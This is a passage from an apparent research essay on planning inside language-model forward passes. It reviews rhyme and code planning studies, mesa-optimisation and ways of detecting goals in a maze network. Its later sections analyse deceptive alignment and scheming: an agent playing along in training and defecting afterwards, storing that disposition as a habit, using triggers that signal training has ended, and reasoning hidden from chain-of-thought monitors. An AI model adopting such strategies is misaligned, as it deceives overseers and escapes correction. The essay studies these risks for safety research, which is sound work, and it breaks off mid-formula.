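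In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a much stronger conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present even in the smallest. Their method needs no features. To shift a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they average the model's activations at the end of lines with each rhyme, then add the difference between the two averages at one token of a new line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the shift, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

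In most models, this shift produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of the second line and had the model complete the line again without seeing the first. The models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and almost as often for shifted lines as for ordinary ones. The earlier words of the second line therefore made the rhyme more likely even without a first line to rhyme with. In a separate test with questions, shifting the expected answer from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart" also made "a" more likely relative to "an" in all 23 models.

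The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Pushing a model can shift its balance between "a" and "an" even if it usually gets "an" wrong without help, so there can be some effect at one billion weights even if reliable success starts at 14 billion. In the couplet tests, Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a modest contribution from the wording of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes that contribution easier to see.

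But the shift may capture the topic of light as well as the rhyme, because lines that end in "-ight" often end in "night", "light" or "bright", and the average difference could include their meaning. If so, "golden" would appear because the model is writing about light, not because it is preparing a rhyme.

The shift worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but it would also work there in a model that never plans and only looks back at that word when producing the rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

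### Information that is present but not used

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this difference directly in 14 models from three families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words. By this evidence alone, all three largest models appear to plan at the line break.

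Activation patching produced a different result. The researchers took pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", patched activations from one line into the other one token at a time, and counted how often the couplet switched to the other line's rhyme.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
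| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures are for patching every layer at once. Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information it stores at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched that model one layer at a time, patching the last word stopped having an effect around layer 30, and patching the line break began to have one, of up to 63%. Five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90% of that effect. The other models continue to use the last word as they generate text, even though the rhyme can also be read at the line break.

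The percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of first lines (the 95% interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%), but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too wide to be chance. Scale alone can't explain it either, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. The experiment tests only the forward condition, because Ma and Rui counted rhymes at the end of the line and didn't measure whether the words before it fitted the new rhyme better.

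Whether an intervention is evidence of planning depends on where in the text it works. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Haiku result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, by suppressing one rhyme and activating another at each token in turn. In one poem, the intervention raised the probability of the new rhyme word, "around", from almost zero to 46%, but only at one token. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication, but that token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, so there were no words left to plan. In a corrected version from July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

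### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count as evidence of planning, a feature active before the model writes the next token must promote a particular later token, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change something in between, and remove the later token from the text. No feature met both conditions. Instead, features for sounds like "et" and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined at the very end of the line to produce "habit". Haiku and Gemma both found a good rhyme, Haiku by planning and Gemma apparently by improvising, so a reader could not tell from the rhyme alone whether the model had planned it.

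The same small model did plan ahead on some programming tasks. The researchers tested it on 60 short tasks that it could solve. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python, this means writing the list's name, a comma, and then an instruction containing the index 1. When the model was about to write the comma, a feature was already promoting that "1", eight tokens further on. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In other tasks, and sometimes for the next token in the same program, the model improvised.

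Some of these cases are more convincing evidence of planning than others. In the sorting example, the earliest feature that promotes the "1" is in the model's first layer, at the word "sorted". In another task, the earliest feature that promotes a "2" in a formula is also in the first layer, at the word "find" in the problem statement, more than 160 tokens before the formula. The model has hardly processed the text by its first layer, so suppressing a feature there may change the program by interfering with how the model reads the task. A third task looks much more like planning. The feature is in layer 17, just before the model starts to write the code, and it promotes "sort". Without it, the model begins a different program that never sorts anything.

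Nainani and colleagues also compared the model with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base version did well on tasks that needed only improvisation and worse on those that involved planning, although it sometimes planned too. They infer that the later training refined an existing ability. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning may develop planning further. Pretraining always supplies the correct earlier text, as in the star-graph experiments, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When a model trains on text it wrote itself, a poor early choice makes everything after it harder, so training can favour words that lead to better text later.

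### How far ahead models look while they reason in writing

A different group from the one that ran the star-graph experiments, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), asked in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* how much of a chain of thought exists in the activations before the model writes it. They trained probes at every token of the written reasoning to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They did this for 12 kinds of task, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on these tasks.

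One task is to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, which the models go through in writing. After the second-last digit, probes found the answer 51% of the time in both the specially trained model and Qwen3-32B, no better than chance. After the last digit, they found it 97% of the time in the specially trained model and 94% of the time in Qwen3-32B. The last digit had been in the prompt all along, but there was no sign that the models had taken it into account before reaching it.

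The upcoming text was just as hard to predict. Except in tasks whose written steps follow a regular pattern, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Probes also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, though they did better when it followed the length of the question, which is available to the model without planning.

On easy factual questions, probes could often predict the answer from the first few words of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues regard this as a vague impression of the answer, not the result of a plan, because these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond at once. But the model's better immediate answers also mean that it could have worked out more in one pass than it had at the start of its reasoning, so the study is a limited measure of ability. A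 model that is free to write its steps has little need to look ahead, so a short horizon in written reasoning is compatible with the much longer no-CoT time horizons of recent models. Probes can also miss information stored in a form they weren't trained to read.

### Alternatives, and how long a target lasts

The studies differ a good deal in what they would need to show before the word "search" applied.

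| Study | Represented target | Distance | Does it shape the words before it? | More than one candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Rhyme word | One line | Yes | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | Noun | Two tokens | Yes, the article | Not shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Rhyme sound | One line | Words change but don't fit better | Not shown |
| Maar and colleagues | Rhyme sound or noun | Up to one line | Yes | Not shown |
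| Ma and Rui | Rhyme sound | About eight tokens | Not tested | Not shown |
| Nainani and colleagues | Piece of code | Mostly within a line of code | Yes | Not shown |
| Xu and colleagues | Next tokens or final answer | About two tokens for most text | Not tested | Not shown |

Only Haiku clearly held two candidates at once, and removing "rabbit" led it to use "habit" instead. This resembles the chess puzzles in which Leela represented two promising lines of play. But both words may have been active simply because they rhyme, with the model using whichever was more strongly active. None of these studies tested whether the model scores each word by how good a line of verse it would allow, so none of them demonstrates search.

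The targets are also short-lived. Haiku's rhyme word matters only until the model writes it at the end of the line. The one case that seems to reach well beyond a sentence is the "2" that Nainani and colleagues trace back to the problem statement, which is one of their least convincing examples. No study followed a target from one sentence into the next, or prevented a model from writing its planned word to see whether it would try again.

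## What follows for inner optimisation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to end a line with "rabbit" affects a few words and then stops mattering. The safety debate is about something more lasting, a network that pursues an objective of its own from one situation to the next. Even if a researcher proved that some forward pass contains a search, it would take several more premises to conclude that the network is a misaligned inner optimiser:

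1. The search ranks its options by a criterion that the network represents.
2. The network applies the same criterion to different inputs.
3. The criterion concerns what happens after the next output.
4. The criterion differs from the training objective.
5. A pass has room to reason about training or oversight.

A network that satisfies the first four conditions could do harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal. The last condition matters for whether it could also hide this from its developers.

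### From a search to a misaligned objective

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which is the criterion a system represents internally, from the behavioural objective, which is whatever it appears to optimise from the outside. Even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so evidence of a represented criterion has to come from inside the network. That evidence is clear for networks that engineers built to plan, such as TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of what a neural network optimiser might look like. The evidence is also good for the small transformers that learned to fit a rule to each sequence. In Leela and Haiku, researchers have found at most two candidates and no score that ranks them by their results.

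The requirement that the criterion stay the same across inputs is easy to overlook, because the usual formalism takes it for granted. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship between training and a mesa-optimiser as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that gives an output for every input. Training selects the weights whose policy does best on the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$, and the network selects its policy by its own objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$. But a forward pass selects one output for one input, so the formula describes a feedforward network only if its passes on different inputs all rank their options by the same $O_{\text{mesa}}$.

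Because its weights are fixed, a network can reuse the same machinery across inputs, but it may not, since different inputs can activate different parts of it. The chess network Leela relies most on one attention head in lines that end in checkmate and uses another more in other lines. In the rhyme and star-graph experiments, the target comes from the input. A different first line, for example, gives the model a different word to aim for. Something like "find a rhyme" stays constant, which training rewarded. These results support the idea that models have reusable machinery for reaching targets, but they are not evidence that a model has a target of its own.

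There is fairly good evidence that a pass can take account of what happens after the next output, at least over short distances. Haiku prepares a word several tokens ahead, and Leela represents its own next moves, but both outcomes lie within the text or the game. A goal that could motivate a system to resist its developers would have to extend much further into the future. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "episode" for the stretch of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise, and asks how goals could come to extend past it. Such goals might arise by accident, or developers might create them by training models on long tasks. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that long-term goals are very unlikely to develop in pretraining. No experiment on a single pass has tested for goals that extend this far.

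A network's criterion can differ from the training objective without anyone noticing. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards the light. A network whose goal is to light the lamp and one whose goal is to press the button will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that the developers meant the lamp, but gradient descent selects the network by its outputs, which are the same in both cases.

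The limited depth of a forward pass may produce fewer mesa-optimisers but make those that do arise more likely to have the wrong objective. It discourages a network from searching, but if the network does search, it also favours a simpler objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain would not. Similarly, training can save a network computation by giving it a more immediate proxy to pursue, so that it can use its few layers to choose a good action. The proxy works as long as pursuing it leads to what training rewards.

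Leela shows why a failure shouldn't automatically be attributed to a wrong objective. It tends to pass up winning sacrifices, which departs from its training objective, but the cause appears to be general caution, and nobody has found another objective that it pursues instead.

### Three places where a goal can be

A goal "in the network" could mean one in the activations of a single forward pass, in the weights, or in text that the network reads, and people often don't say which they mean. Suppose, for example, that a network steers a warehouse robot by taking in a map and outputting one step per forward pass. It has learned to head for red objects, like the maze agent that learned to approach red things instead of doors.

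In its first pass, the network finds a red crate 30 squares to the east. It compares how far each of the four neighbouring squares is from the crate. The square to the east is 29 away and the others are 31, so the robot steps east. This target exists only in the activations, and the crate's position and the four distances are gone when the pass ends.

The weights still contain the preference for squares nearer to something red, so the next pass locates the crate again and produces another step east. After 30 passes the robot arrives. If a worker carries it back ten squares, it walks them again, and if someone moves the crate, the robot follows. An observer would call the robot determined, but each pass computes no more than one step ahead and uses no memory of the pass before. The robot keeps pursuing the crate because the weights produce the same criterion in every pass.

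The robot gets stuck when a long shelf stands between it and the crate. To get round the shelf, it would first have to move away from the crate, which its criterion scores as a loss, so it stays where it is or shuffles back and forth. If its training had included many such shelves, the network might have learned to estimate walking distance instead of straight-line distance, and one step of look-ahead would again be enough. With an obstacle unlike any in training, it would have to plan more than one step ahead.

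A robot that can write could keep a plan outside the forward pass. It could write "go to the north end of the shelf, then turn east" and read the note before every later step. The plan could then cover 20 moves even if each pass chose only one. If someone deleted the note, the robot would lose the plan, but the preference in its weights might lead it to write another. If the goal had instead come from a user's written request to fetch a blue box, deleting the request would also remove the goal.

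So a network can be persistent without being far-sighted. It can persist with very little depth, because its weights rebuild the same criterion on each pass. Foresight requires enough depth within the pass, notes, or judgements that training has already put into the weights. For example, the one-step robot could pursue red objects for years without discovering that disabling a worker would help.

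The language-model experiments mostly concern the first of these places, the activations. They track a target through one or a few forward passes, so they can't show whether the weights would produce a related target in a different conversation. To establish that, researchers would have to find the network using the same criterion on many unrelated inputs.

### An optimiser that only predicts

The transformers that fit a rule to each sequence are the clearest case of ordinary training producing an optimisation process inside a forward pass. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) calls this kind of behaviour "mesa-optimization", a term von Oswald and colleagues also used in the title of their later paper. When the 2022 paper appeared, the researcher davidad called it strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimisers are real in practice, according to the forum post *Paper: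 Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that it is vacuous to call something an optimiser if it can't adapt to a changed objective.

Under the 2019 definition, davidad has the better case. The small transformers search through possible rules for continuing a sequence, much as training searches through possible weights. It is fair to object that the one-layer network hardly searches, since it takes a single step from a fixed starting point, or that it can compute the direction of improvement without computing the score itself. These objections are weaker for deeper networks, which refine their answer over several layers. The definition also doesn't require the network to predict how its output will affect the world.

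This case is harmless because the network doesn't predict the consequences of its output. A network that fits a matrix to a sequence selects a prediction because it matches the earlier items. It doesn't favour predictions that would make the next item easier to guess, since its selection criterion doesn't include any effects of its output. The fitted rule also disappears at the end of the sequence.

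Even so, the inner process's objective can differ from the training objective. Training rewards accuracy on the next item, while the inner process minimises error on earlier ones. Suppose a sequence starts by doubling and then switches to halving: 1, 2, 4, 2. The single multiplier that best fits these three steps is 18/21, or about 0.86, so the network predicts 1.7. The correct answer under the new rule is 1. The inner process has minimised its own error and still given a poor answer. This fits the description of a misaligned mesa-optimiser, which pursues a proxy that served well in training and fails when conditions change. But the result is an inaccurate number, and nothing in the process would resist correction.

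The 2019 term therefore covers more than the danger it was coined for, since it applies to a harmless curve-fitting procedure. It also excludes a missile that steers towards its target by formula. To learn whether an inner process is dangerous, researchers have to ask whether it optimises, what its criterion is about and how broad its scope is.

Researchers also don't know how far the result extends beyond the cases they have worked out. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that the trained transformer performs one step of gradient descent if the data satisfy a certain condition, but that in general it won't perform ordinary gradient descent on the problem studied. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that transformers can solve simple learning tasks by mesa-optimisation, but lists the range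 of objectives they can support as a key unknown. *No Convincing Evidence for Gradient Descent in Activation Space* rejects the evidence in two papers that claimed to find such a process.

Matching performance is particularly weak evidence. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites a 12-layer transformer that did about as well as a small network trained for 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples. The commenter infers that the transformer has learned something close to a general learning algorithm. That may be true, but 12 layers can't carry out 5,000 steps that each depend on the last. The transformer must have reached a similar answer through a much shorter computation, and we can't tell from its accuracy what that computation is.

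### The many-pass view

Some people accept that a feedforward network can't do much optimising by itself and conclude that the question hardly matters, because a language model can compare options openly in a chain of thought. They think the danger comes from running many passes in a loop, and that it will grow as developers give models longer memories and more ways to review their own thinking.

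The many-pass view explains current systems well, since the best evidence of long plans comes from written reasoning. A model that can write out a plot to seize power does so over many passes, so this ability is no evidence that one pass could devise the same plot, though it is commonly mistaken for such evidence. Image-segmentation networks, which label the objects in a picture, also learn a good deal about people and machines, yet few people expect one to scheme during a forward pass.

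But the loop can't be the whole explanation, because something has to determine which plans the model writes down and which it follows. The warehouse robot gets its route round the shelf from its note, but its interest in red crates comes from its weights. Each token of a written plan comes from a forward pass, so if the weights favour one kind of outcome, that preference can shape thousands of passes without being stated in the text. A reader might therefore understand the plan and still be wrong about why the model chose it.

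The two views lead to different worries about oversight. If both the goal and the plan are in the text, careful reading could catch a misaligned agent. If the goal is in the weights and only the plan is in the text, a reader can spot a harmful plan but may miss a harmful goal that has so far produced acceptable plans. A reader could also miss a plan that fits entirely within one pass, although current evidence suggests that such plans are short.

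### Optimisation by degrees

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* treats inner optimisation as a matter of degree. On this account, GPT-2 does a little, GPT-3 somewhat more and GPT-4 more still, and no model will be the first mesa-optimiser. The essay describes a similar range for long-term planning. A language model that reasons step by step is at the low end, one with a good external memory is in the middle, and a system that simulates large parts of the world and searches the simulations for the outcome it prefers is at the top.

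If this is right, researchers could study weak forms of optimisation now and perhaps measure how they grow with scale, but they would have no clear warning sign to wait for. The essay describes the first consequence as encouraging, but reports increased pessimism about finding a general tool that could detect whether a model is optimising.

According to the essay, gradual growth inside a network can still cause abrupt changes in behaviour. In the corridor example, the agent had no preference after two rounds of value iteration but a clear one after the third. If resisting oversight helps a model only in plans of some minimum length, a model that can plan almost that far might likewise show no sign of resisting. The mechanisms probably do develop gradually, but that is not a good reason to expect warning signs to appear gradually too.

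Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt about whether "inner objective" is the right concept. In much of the theory, a system has a goal slot connected to an engine that can pursue any goal placed in it. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness and contrasts it with a messy kind, in which apparent goals emerge from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires. He thinks people are somewhere in between. A bond trader may act on instincts that took years to acquire. These can work better than reasoning explicitly about every trade, but they would work poorly in another market. It isn't clear which parts of such a skill are goals and which are beliefs or abilities.

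A feedforward network seems likely to be messy in this way, because it is under strong pressure to use heuristics and its look-ahead, where researchers have found any, competes with other influences on the output. This messiness also makes it harder for training to turn a harmless model into a deceptive one. A small change could redirect a system that stored its goal in one separate place, but in a messy network many heuristics and attention patterns would have to change together before the new goal improved performance.

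Carlsmith points out that messiness doesn't guarantee safety, because people are messy and still seek power and deceive one another. But messiness weakens predictions about what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. A network whose behaviour comes from many local preferences may not move towards any single outcome when those preferences conflict. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would give a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but noted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

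### Deceptive alignment and the length of a pass

The most serious version of the problem is deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned mesa-optimiser behaves well in training so that training won't change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this: the objective must extend beyond the next weight update, the system must know roughly what it is being selected for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

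"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent in a small grid that wants to reach corner B, while training rewards corner A. The agent plays five rounds, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds and to B in the other three, it reaches B three times. An agent that understood this would therefore go to A until training ended.

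Carlsmith uses the narrower term "scheming" for models that do well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for themselves or other AIs. In 2023, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained with the standard methods of the time. One of his main reasons for comfort is that schemers have to do extra reasoning. He divides this reasoning into deciding to play along with training, checking whether the time has come to stop, and, for some schemers, secretly undermining their developers in the meantime.

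To estimate how much computation the decision to scheme would take by itself, Carlsmith imagines a feedforward network with 1,000 layers and at most 10,000 sequential steps. If the reasoning takes ten steps and the network starts its real task only afterwards, the reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available computation. In return, a schemer may have a simpler goal than an honest model, since many different goals would motivate scheming. Carlsmith estimates that the simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the network's weights, and he concludes that the extra computation probably matters more than this saving. He describes the calculation as very rough.

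The calculation may understate how many layers the reasoning would take up, because it treats a step of reasoning as if it were a step of arithmetic. In Subramani's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could connect only two or three fairly obscure facts in one pass, although a pass through a large model contains thousands of elementary operations in sequence. If each step of reasoning took ten layers, ten steps would occupy a tenth of Carlsmith's 1,000-layer network and all of a 100-layer one. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, a network can do some of this reasoning alongside its main task, so the reasoning would take fewer layers away from that task.

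If new deceptive reasoning doesn't fit into a single forward pass, a model has to do it in text. Some people therefore hope that developers can get useful research from models and read their text for signs of plotting. This assumes that serious deception takes more sequential steps than one pass allows, while useful research can be done with short passes and written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues explain that a long run needn't weaken this argument, because the longest chain of hidden steps in the whole run is no longer than in one pass, even if the agent summarises its earlier work, stores written memories or exchanges messages with other agents. The hidden chain can be longer if the memories or messages consist of vectors. They also note that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, for reasons that remain unclear.

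One sceptic about deception within a single forward pass points out that GPT-4 struggled to multiply two five-digit numbers without writing anything, although training rewards correct arithmetic far more directly than it rewards plotting. A defender of the worry replied that deciding to deceive takes only about six steps, and that language models already predict what a liar in a conversation will say next. Both points are reasonable, but each has limits. Networks of fixed depth can in principle multiply long numbers, so GPT-4's failure is better evidence about what training finds than about how much depth deception needs. And a model can predict a liar's next words from cues in the conversation, without starting from a goal of its own and working out that lying would help achieve it.

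### A disposition needs no fresh reasoning

The strongest reply to the argument from shallow passes is that a model needn't work out its strategy in every pass. It might conclude a few times, perhaps in long written reasoning, that it should do well in training, and later updates could store that conclusion in its weights. For the rest of training, each pass would only have to act on the stored conclusion, much as the warehouse robot acts on its preference for red.

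Carlsmith considers this possibility but notes that once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, the goal that led to it no longer helps reduce the training loss. Training might then remove the goal and keep the conclusion, leaving a model that behaves well without pursuing that goal.

Storage also works better for some parts of scheming than for others. A model can store the decision to cooperate, because it is always the same, but it can't store the answer to whether it is safe to stop cooperating now, because that depends on the present situation, including traps that developers may have set. It could instead learn a simple trigger, such as a particular sign that training is over, which a shallow pass can recognise but developers can imitate.

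The grid example shows how little a fixed disposition gains without good recognition of opportunities. If the agent can't tell which round it is in, Hubinger and colleagues calculate that its best policy is to go to B at random with a probability of about 0.6. The weights could simply contain this policy, because it requires no reasoning within a round. But the agent then reaches B only 1.13 times on average, compared with three times for an agent that knows when training ends. It also has just a 16% chance of getting through both training rounds without being changed.

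*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites 2024 work in which researchers implanted deceptive behaviour in models and safety training failed to remove it. The paper also cites evidence that frontier models can do several steps of reasoning without writing them down. Neither finding shows a model devising a deceptive strategy within a single forward pass, because researchers supplied the strategy in the first case and the questions in the second.

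*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) claims that a model needs sufficient reasoning both to formulate a deceptive strategy and to maintain one. The first part is plausible, but the implanted behaviour is evidence against the second, at least for strategies simple enough to work as habits. A strategy that has to adapt to new forms of oversight would still need fresh reasoning.

The sceptic also doubts that training would build machinery for betrayal that goes unused during training. The defender replies that most of it would be in constant use, because the same ability to choose actions by their results would produce good behaviour in training and bad behaviour later. That answers the objection for a model that already has a general planner and a lasting goal. In a model made mostly of heuristics, the rule for when to defect would be a separate addition that didn't improve performance in training,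 and it is hard to see why gradient descent would produce it. Wheaton argues that the order of events is decisive, because a model would have to acquire a long-term goal and an understanding of its situation before training gave it the goal its developers intended. Wheaton considers the dangerous orderings unlikely.

How a deceptive disposition first arises also affects whether anyone could notice it. If a model has to reason in text to reach the disposition, that reasoning appears in its training records before the disposition becomes a habit, and developers have a chance to read it. There may never be any such text if gradient descent can build the disposition directly.

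## How a goal inside a forward pass could be detected

A disposition that never appears in a model's text could still show in its activations, or in its behaviour on well-chosen inputs. To establish that a single forward pass pursues a goal, researchers would have to find an outcome that the network represents, such as a rhyme or a square in a maze, and a criterion by which it ranks outcomes. They would also have to trace a causal route from the criterion to the output, and show that changing the criterion changes the choice in the way they would predict from the new criterion.

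Finding a plan isn't enough to identify the goal behind it. Haiku's plan to use "rabbit" would serve a model that aims to rhyme, one that aims to amuse the reader, or one that merely continues the text as a typical poet would. The goal determines which plan the network would form on a different input, and a plan found on one input doesn't show that. Similarly, someone going to the kitchen for a banana will probably take an apple if the bananas are gone, because the banana served a larger purpose.

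### One maze and two goals

Suppose a network guides a mouse through mazes, choosing each step in one forward pass from a picture of the whole maze. In training, the cheese is always in the top-right corner, so the network might have learned to go to the cheese or to the corner. Both goals lead to the same route in every training maze, so even recovering the whole route from the activations wouldn't show which goal the network has.

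Researchers therefore need mazes in which the cheese lies somewhere else. There the two goals predict different results:

| Test | If the goal is the cheese | If the goal is the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cheese at the bottom right | The mouse goes to the bottom right | The mouse goes to the top right |
| Train a probe to read the cheese's position | The probe works | The probe may work anyway |
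| Patch in cheese-related activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | The mouse heads for the cheese's position in that other maze | The route stays the same |
| Write a false cheese position into the activations | The mouse goes to the false position | The route stays the same |
| Write a false corner position into the activations | The route stays the same | The mouse goes to the false position |

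Writing in a false position is retargeting, in which researchers choose a new target and set the activations by hand.

Each test can mislead. A mouse that walks past the cheese may not be pursuing it, or the network may fail to recognise cheese in an unfamiliar place. A mouse that reaches the corner may be following the simple rule "prefer up and right" without representing a destination. A maze in which the route to the corner begins with a long detour downwards would show whether it is following that rule.

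A probe may find the cheese's position even in a maze-solving network whose only goal is to reach the corner, because the cheese is visible in the input image. It may also miss the position in a network whose goal is to reach the cheese. Activation patching needs a control that disrupts the network equally but leaves the cheese's represented position unchanged. Retargeting fails if researchers edit one copy of the target while the network uses another.

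Even successful retargeting does not show that the criterion is met, because a simple rule such as "step towards the cheese signal" would also pass. To find a ranking, researchers could look for values that rise from square to square as the cheese gets closer, as in value iteration, and then raise the value of a square in a dead end. If the network compares those values, the mouse should go into the dead end.

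### The cheese and the corner in a real network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports tests like these on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. In training, the cheese lay at a random position in the "corner", meaning the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

The researchers examined about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers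 controlled for the number of steps the mouse would have to walk, so visual closeness to the cheese seems to trigger the pursuit.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context selects among them. The same data would also fit a single goal that weighs nearness to the cheese against nearness to the corner. Behaviour in these mazes doesn't show which description is right, but it rules out both simple goals in the table.

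About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that works like a coarse map of the maze. By inspecting these maps, the researchers found 11 channels that mark the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route mostly by marking where the cheese is, although they also carry something else that affects it.

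By setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a large positive value, the researchers could often make the mouse walk to the matching spot and ignore the real cheese. They couldn't send it everywhere, and places near its usual path from bottom left to top right were the easiest to reach. They measured success by the typical probability of each step on the way to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that nobody has found.

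They also computed the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it changed little.

The maze experiments found a represented target and a causal route from it to the mouse's steps. The patching experiments on Leela also traced a causal route, from a represented future move to the present one, but they disrupted that information, whereas the maze researchers wrote in a target they chose. The maze experiments are less informative about the criterion, because editing a channel seems to change where the network represents the cheese as being, not how much it favours cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

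### Looking for the objective itself

Mini and colleagues knew what to look for because the cheese was visible in the maze. When a goal is less obvious, some researchers hope to find it without first working out how the rest of the network operates.

One attempt to locate a model's objective was to train a small model on one reward until it had learned its environment well, then train it on a second reward in the same environment. Since the model had little left to learn about the environment, the second round should mostly have changed its objective, and the change in the weights should have shown where the objective was. In the maze, this would mean training the mouse to fetch cheese, then to reach a door, and comparing the weights before and after the second round.

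The researcher then subtracted the weight change produced by training on the second reward from the original weights, hoping for a model that avoided that reward, and retrained the result briefly to restore its general ability. The method failed, as the model showed no tendency to avoid the reward. The method assumes that a network works out its actions each time from its knowledge and its objective, but training can also alter learned habits directly. A further proposal is to train copies of the model on many unrelated rewards and average the weight changes, so that the incidental ones cancel out.

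Other researchers would look for a search process first. A general search procedure needs a target as input, so finding the procedure might lead them to the goal. But a network can reach targets without anything that looks like a search. One recurrent network, trained to draw the route through small mazes, appears to fill in the dead ends until only the route remains. This method works for any start and finish, but it doesn't list or score candidate routes, so researchers looking for those steps would miss it.

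A more basic objection is that there may be no goal module to find, because the network's goals may be messy in Carlsmith's sense and emerge from many heuristics. The maze network fits this description fairly well, since it tracks the cheese in at least 11 places and pursues it only under some conditions. Defenders of the search reply that a model capable of long deceptive plans would need an explicit objective to judge them by. That is plausible, but people carry out long plans without any obvious single place in the brain that holds their objectives. If the objection is right, failing to find a module is weak evidence that a network has no goals.

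### Measuring goals from behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) assess goal-directedness from a system's behaviour rather than its internal mechanism. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a proposed goal improves predictions of the system's choices compared with random guessing.

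The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes. For every average score that a system could achieve, it uses the most random policy that achieves that score. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of competence. The measure then takes whichever of these policies, $\pi^*$, best predicts the observed policy $\pi$:

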